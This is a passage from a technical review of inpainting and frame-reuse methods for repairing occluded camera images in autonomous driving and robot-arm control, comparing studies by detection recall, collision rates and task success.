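| Stable Diffusion (400 images, no scattered specks) | 0.731 | 0.339 | 566 | 8.6 s |
| Copying from an aligned clean frame | 0.988 | 0.967 | 49 | 0.8 ms |

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which removes specks but also blurs detail. Stable Diffusion takes 8.6 seconds, which is far too slow for driving because a car at 50 km/h travels about 120 metres in that time.

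*REVIVE* describes the 0.967 in the last row as an upper bound. The "aligned clean frame" was the same photograph before the researchers added the blockage, so this repair pasted the correct pixels back in. The result shows that the masks were accurate and that the detector works on correctly restored pixels, but not how well a car could do with a frame from a moment earlier. When the researchers copied pixels from a clean image of a different scene, recall was 0.586, about the same as with no repair.

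#### A gate that needs the answer

*REVIVE* uses the median filter for scattered specks and Stable Diffusion for the other four patterns. These are the two weakest methods in the table. Accepting every repair lowered recall to 0.304, but with the quality gate, recall rose to 0.608.

The gate accepts a repair if it doesn't lower the detector's recall, adds no false detections, and has an SSIM of at least 0.5. It accepted 25.8% of repairs. When it rejected one, the researchers used the detections from the unrepaired image instead, so recall couldn't fall below 0.588, the level without repair.

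All three checks compare the repair with the clean frame or with the detector's results on it, and a car with paint on its lens doesn't have that frame. *REVIVE* suggests substitutes, such as checking for consistency over time or disagreement with other sensors, but leaves them to future work. The 0.608 is therefore a best case for this set of repairs, and it is lower than the 0.667 that LaMa reached without sorting the patterns or using a gate.

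A smaller test used more realistic shapes, applying the outlines of 75 real marks from a dataset of raindrops on windscreens to clean driving images. LaMa raised the F1 score from 0.700 to 0.836, and Telea raised it to 0.828. Inpainting may work better here because raindrops leave more of each object visible, but the test reproduced only the shapes of the drops, not the way they bend light.

### Why a more similar image can be a worse one

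Similarity scores depend on every pixel, while detecting a pedestrian can depend on a few hundred. Suppose a black square covers 10,000 pixels, of which 9,500 are road with a brightness of 100 and 500 are a pedestrian with a brightness of 60. Painting the whole square the colour of the road reduces the total squared error from

9,500 × 100² + 500 × 60² = 96.8 million

to 500 × 40² = 0.8 million. The error has fallen by 99%, but the pedestrian is still missing.

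This explains how similarity can rise while recall stays flat, as it nearly did with Telea. Recall falls only if the repair also interferes with objects that the detector could still find in the blocked image. A generator might extend a half-hidden car into a bus, or change its outline so much that the detector's box no longer matches. It can also add objects. The detector made 566 false detections in 400 images repaired with Stable Diffusion, compared with 193 in 500 unrepaired ones. The repaired images had a slightly higher SSIM, although the two figures cover different sets of images.

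The same gap appears in segmentation. *Coarse-to-fine Task-driven Inpainting for Geoscience Images* (2022) tested repairs on aerial photographs with a segmentation network trained on clean images. Blocked regions lowered mIoU from 0.440 to 0.355. The paper's method, which takes the later task into account, raised it to 0.433. A rival method produced images closer to the originals, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio (a measure based on squared error) of 30.9 decibels against 29.2, but its mIoU was lower, at 0.418.

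### When is an earlier frame safe to reuse?

*REVIVE* also shifted the clean frame sideways before copying from it, to imitate a camera that had moved:

| Shift in pixels | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.967 | 0.802 | 0.665 | 0.618 | 0.595 | 0.578 |

Part of this decline comes from how the test counts matches. If a box w pixels wide moves sideways by s pixels, its overlap with the original box is

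IoU = (w − s) / (w + s)

which is below 0.5 whenever s is more than a third of w. At a shift of 40 pixels, the detector can find a car 100 pixels wide and still get no credit. A 2-pixel shift moves a box too little to matter for almost any object, so the first drop must have another cause. The scattered pattern may contribute, because each copied speck would no longer match the pixels around it.

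On the road, small shifts are hard to avoid. The small camera from the first section has a focal length equivalent to 2,000 pixels. If it records 30 frames a second on a car travelling at 50 km/h, a kerb 20 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side moves about 7 pixels in the image between consecutive frames. At 100 metres ahead, the kerb moves only 0.3 pixels. Reusing an earlier frame is therefore safest for distant scenery, or when the car is stopped or moving very slowly. The frame must also be recent, because even a perfectly aligned one can't show a child who has since stepped off the pavement.

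#### A two-second-old frame

In *Hidden Hazards* (November 2026), Guo and Song tested an older frame on a different task, which was to plan a car's path over the next few seconds. They used vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. They covered about 28% of the front camera's image with a simulated blob of dirt, placed either over a road user in the car's path or elsewhere. To check whether the planned path would hit anyone, they used the recorded movements of the other road users.

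When the blob covered the hazard, the collision rate of the planner AutoVLA rose from 16.1% to 20.9%. When the blob was elsewhere, the rate was 16.9%, an increase small enough to be due to chance. In 92% of the scenes where only the dirty image led to a collision, AutoVLA planned a longer path than it did with the clean image, as if the road behind the blob were empty.

The repair method, TRF-G, compares each frame with the last clean one and marks blocks that have lost most of their texture. If the marked blocks cover a quarter of the image or less, it copies that area from the clean frame. If they cover more, it normally replaces the whole image. The table gives collision rates in percent on roughly 590 new scenes.

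| Image and repair | Source of the new pixels | AutoVLA | Qwen-Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no repair | – | 19.8 | 5.2 |
| Dirty, no repair | – | 25.6 | 13.4 |
| Dirty, inpainting | Neighbouring pixels | 27.3 | 10.0 |
| Dirty, ProPainter (a video inpainting network) | Recent frames, including the clean one | 24.2 | 8.3 |
| Dirty, TRF-G | Clean frame from 2 seconds earlier | 21.5 | 7.3 |

The earlier frame gave the lowest rate for AutoVLA and close to the lowest for Qwen-Drive. Inpainting made no statistically clear difference to AutoVLA but helped Qwen-Drive. Some of the hazard may have remained visible in the blocked area, although Guo and Song argue that such an area holds no trace of it. Their simulated dirt lets through 35% of a blurred version of the scene, and increasing local contrast alone also lowered Qwen-Drive's rate, to 10.9%.

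Aligning the old frame with the new one made the results worse. The alignment assumed that the scene was flat, which works for the road surface but stretches nearby objects. In an earlier set of scenes, AutoVLA's collision rate was 18.2% when the marked area was copied with alignment, 17.5% when it was copied without alignment, and 15.5% when the whole frame was replaced.

These results seem to conflict with *REVIVE*'s, where a shift of a few pixels undid most of the benefit. But planning mainly depends on whether something is in the road, while *REVIVE*'s test requires each box to be in nearly the right place. The cars were also slow. In the main set of 691 scenes, their median speed was 1.9 metres per second, and more than a third were stationary.

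The test also always supplied a clean frame from two seconds earlier. Mud stays on the lens, so after a minute the last clean frame is a minute old. Copying that frame can help a car slow down safely just after a splash, but not continue its journey. Replacing the whole image also discards current information from the clear part of the view. A repair that copies old frames too readily can do harm even when the lens is clean. For Qwen-Drive on clean images, reusing the old frame whenever the detector marked anything gave a collision rate of 6.2%, compared with 4.3% for TRF-G.

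### Robot arms

Two other 2026 studies repaired the images that simulated robot arms used to carry out tasks.

In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) added black patches and noise to the camera images partway through a task. They repaired the images with Telea inpainting and a denoising filter, and left the robot's control model, X-VLA, unchanged. Their quality gate needs no clean frame, unlike the one in *REVIVE*. It estimates the noise in the current image and looks for nearly black rectangles, and starts a repair if it finds enough of either.

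*Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on pairs of clean and damaged images. The network repaired every image before passing it to one of two control models, π0.5 or the smaller SmolVLA. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Control model and tasks | Damage | Without repair | With repair |
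|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA, LIBERO-MAX | 8% of image blocked, plus noise | 53.3 | 60.7 |
| X-VLA, LIBERO-MAX | 16% of image blocked, plus stronger noise | 28.0 | 34.7 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | None | 90 | 89 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | Black square in the centre | 65 | 89 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | Water drops | 68 | 87 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | Noise | 87 | 79 |
| SmolVLA, LIBERO-10 | None | 43 | 33 |
| SmolVLA, LIBERO-10 | Black square in the centre | 16 | 11 |
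| SmolVLA, Meta-World | None | 58 | 47 |
| SmolVLA, Meta-World | Black square in the centre | 33 | 41 |

In the X-VLA test, the repair changed 33 of 300 trials from failure to success and 12 from success to failure. We can't tell how much of the gain came from filling the patches, because the noise increased along with the blocked area and the repair treated both. The gate's benefit is also unproven, since the overall success rate was 47.7% with the gate and 47.3% when every image was repaired. The gate detects nearly black rectangles, so brown mud might not trigger it.

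Before the recovery from 65% to 89% behind an opaque square, the repair network had trained on a successful run of each of the ten tasks in the test, with the same kinds of damage. It could learn what usually belongs in the middle of those scenes, so the result does not overturn the limit on guessing. A network repairing images of a street could not train on the exact scenes it would meet. Even in this test, the repair reduced SmolVLA's success on clean images by 10 or 11 points, so a system should switch it on only when it detects damage.

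### What has been tested on segmentation

*REVIVE*, *Hidden Hazards* and the two robot studies don't test how well a segmentation network labels the scene in a repaired image. *REVIVE* scores segmentation only for the network that outlines the blockage. The strongest segmentation evidence concerns water, which usually leaves more of the image recoverable. In *I Can See Clearly Now*, Porav, Bruls and Newman (2019) argue that drops bend and dim light in a structured way, so software can learn to reverse the distortion. They drove around Oxford with two lenses 29 mm apart, one wet and one dry, and trained a network to turn the wet view into the dry one.

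| Test | Clean | Wet | Wet, retrained segmentation network | Wet, repaired image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes with simulated drops, mIoU | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Oxford with real drops, road-marking IoU | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Repairing the image worked better than retraining in both tests, and by a wide margin on real drops. In the later experiment with a monitor behind wet glass, Porav and colleagues raised mIoU from 0.18 to 0.63 by repairing the images; the score through dry glass was 0.71. However, on another dataset the repair network did poorly on blurred drops, because its training images contained none. Drops close to a lens are usually blurred, so the network may not work as well on a car camera without further training.

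Newer work has not closed this gap. In *UDA-Restoration*, Bibi and Kamal (2026) evaluate repaired driving images with three segmentation networks, but the damage comes from weather, noise, blur and similar effects rather than a blocked lens. The aerial test did involve missing regions, but land cover is easier to guess than a pedestrian because it often continues across the missing area.

A system can also fill the gap and label it together. *Guidance and Evaluation* (2020) alternates between the two so that each improves the other, and it produced more accurate label maps than methods that fill in the whole image before labeling it. But its labels for the missing area are still guesses. Any repair also removes the visible sign of the missing area, so the system should send the occlusion mask with the repaired image to the software that plans the car's path. Otherwise, that software can't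 distinguish observed empty road from invented road.
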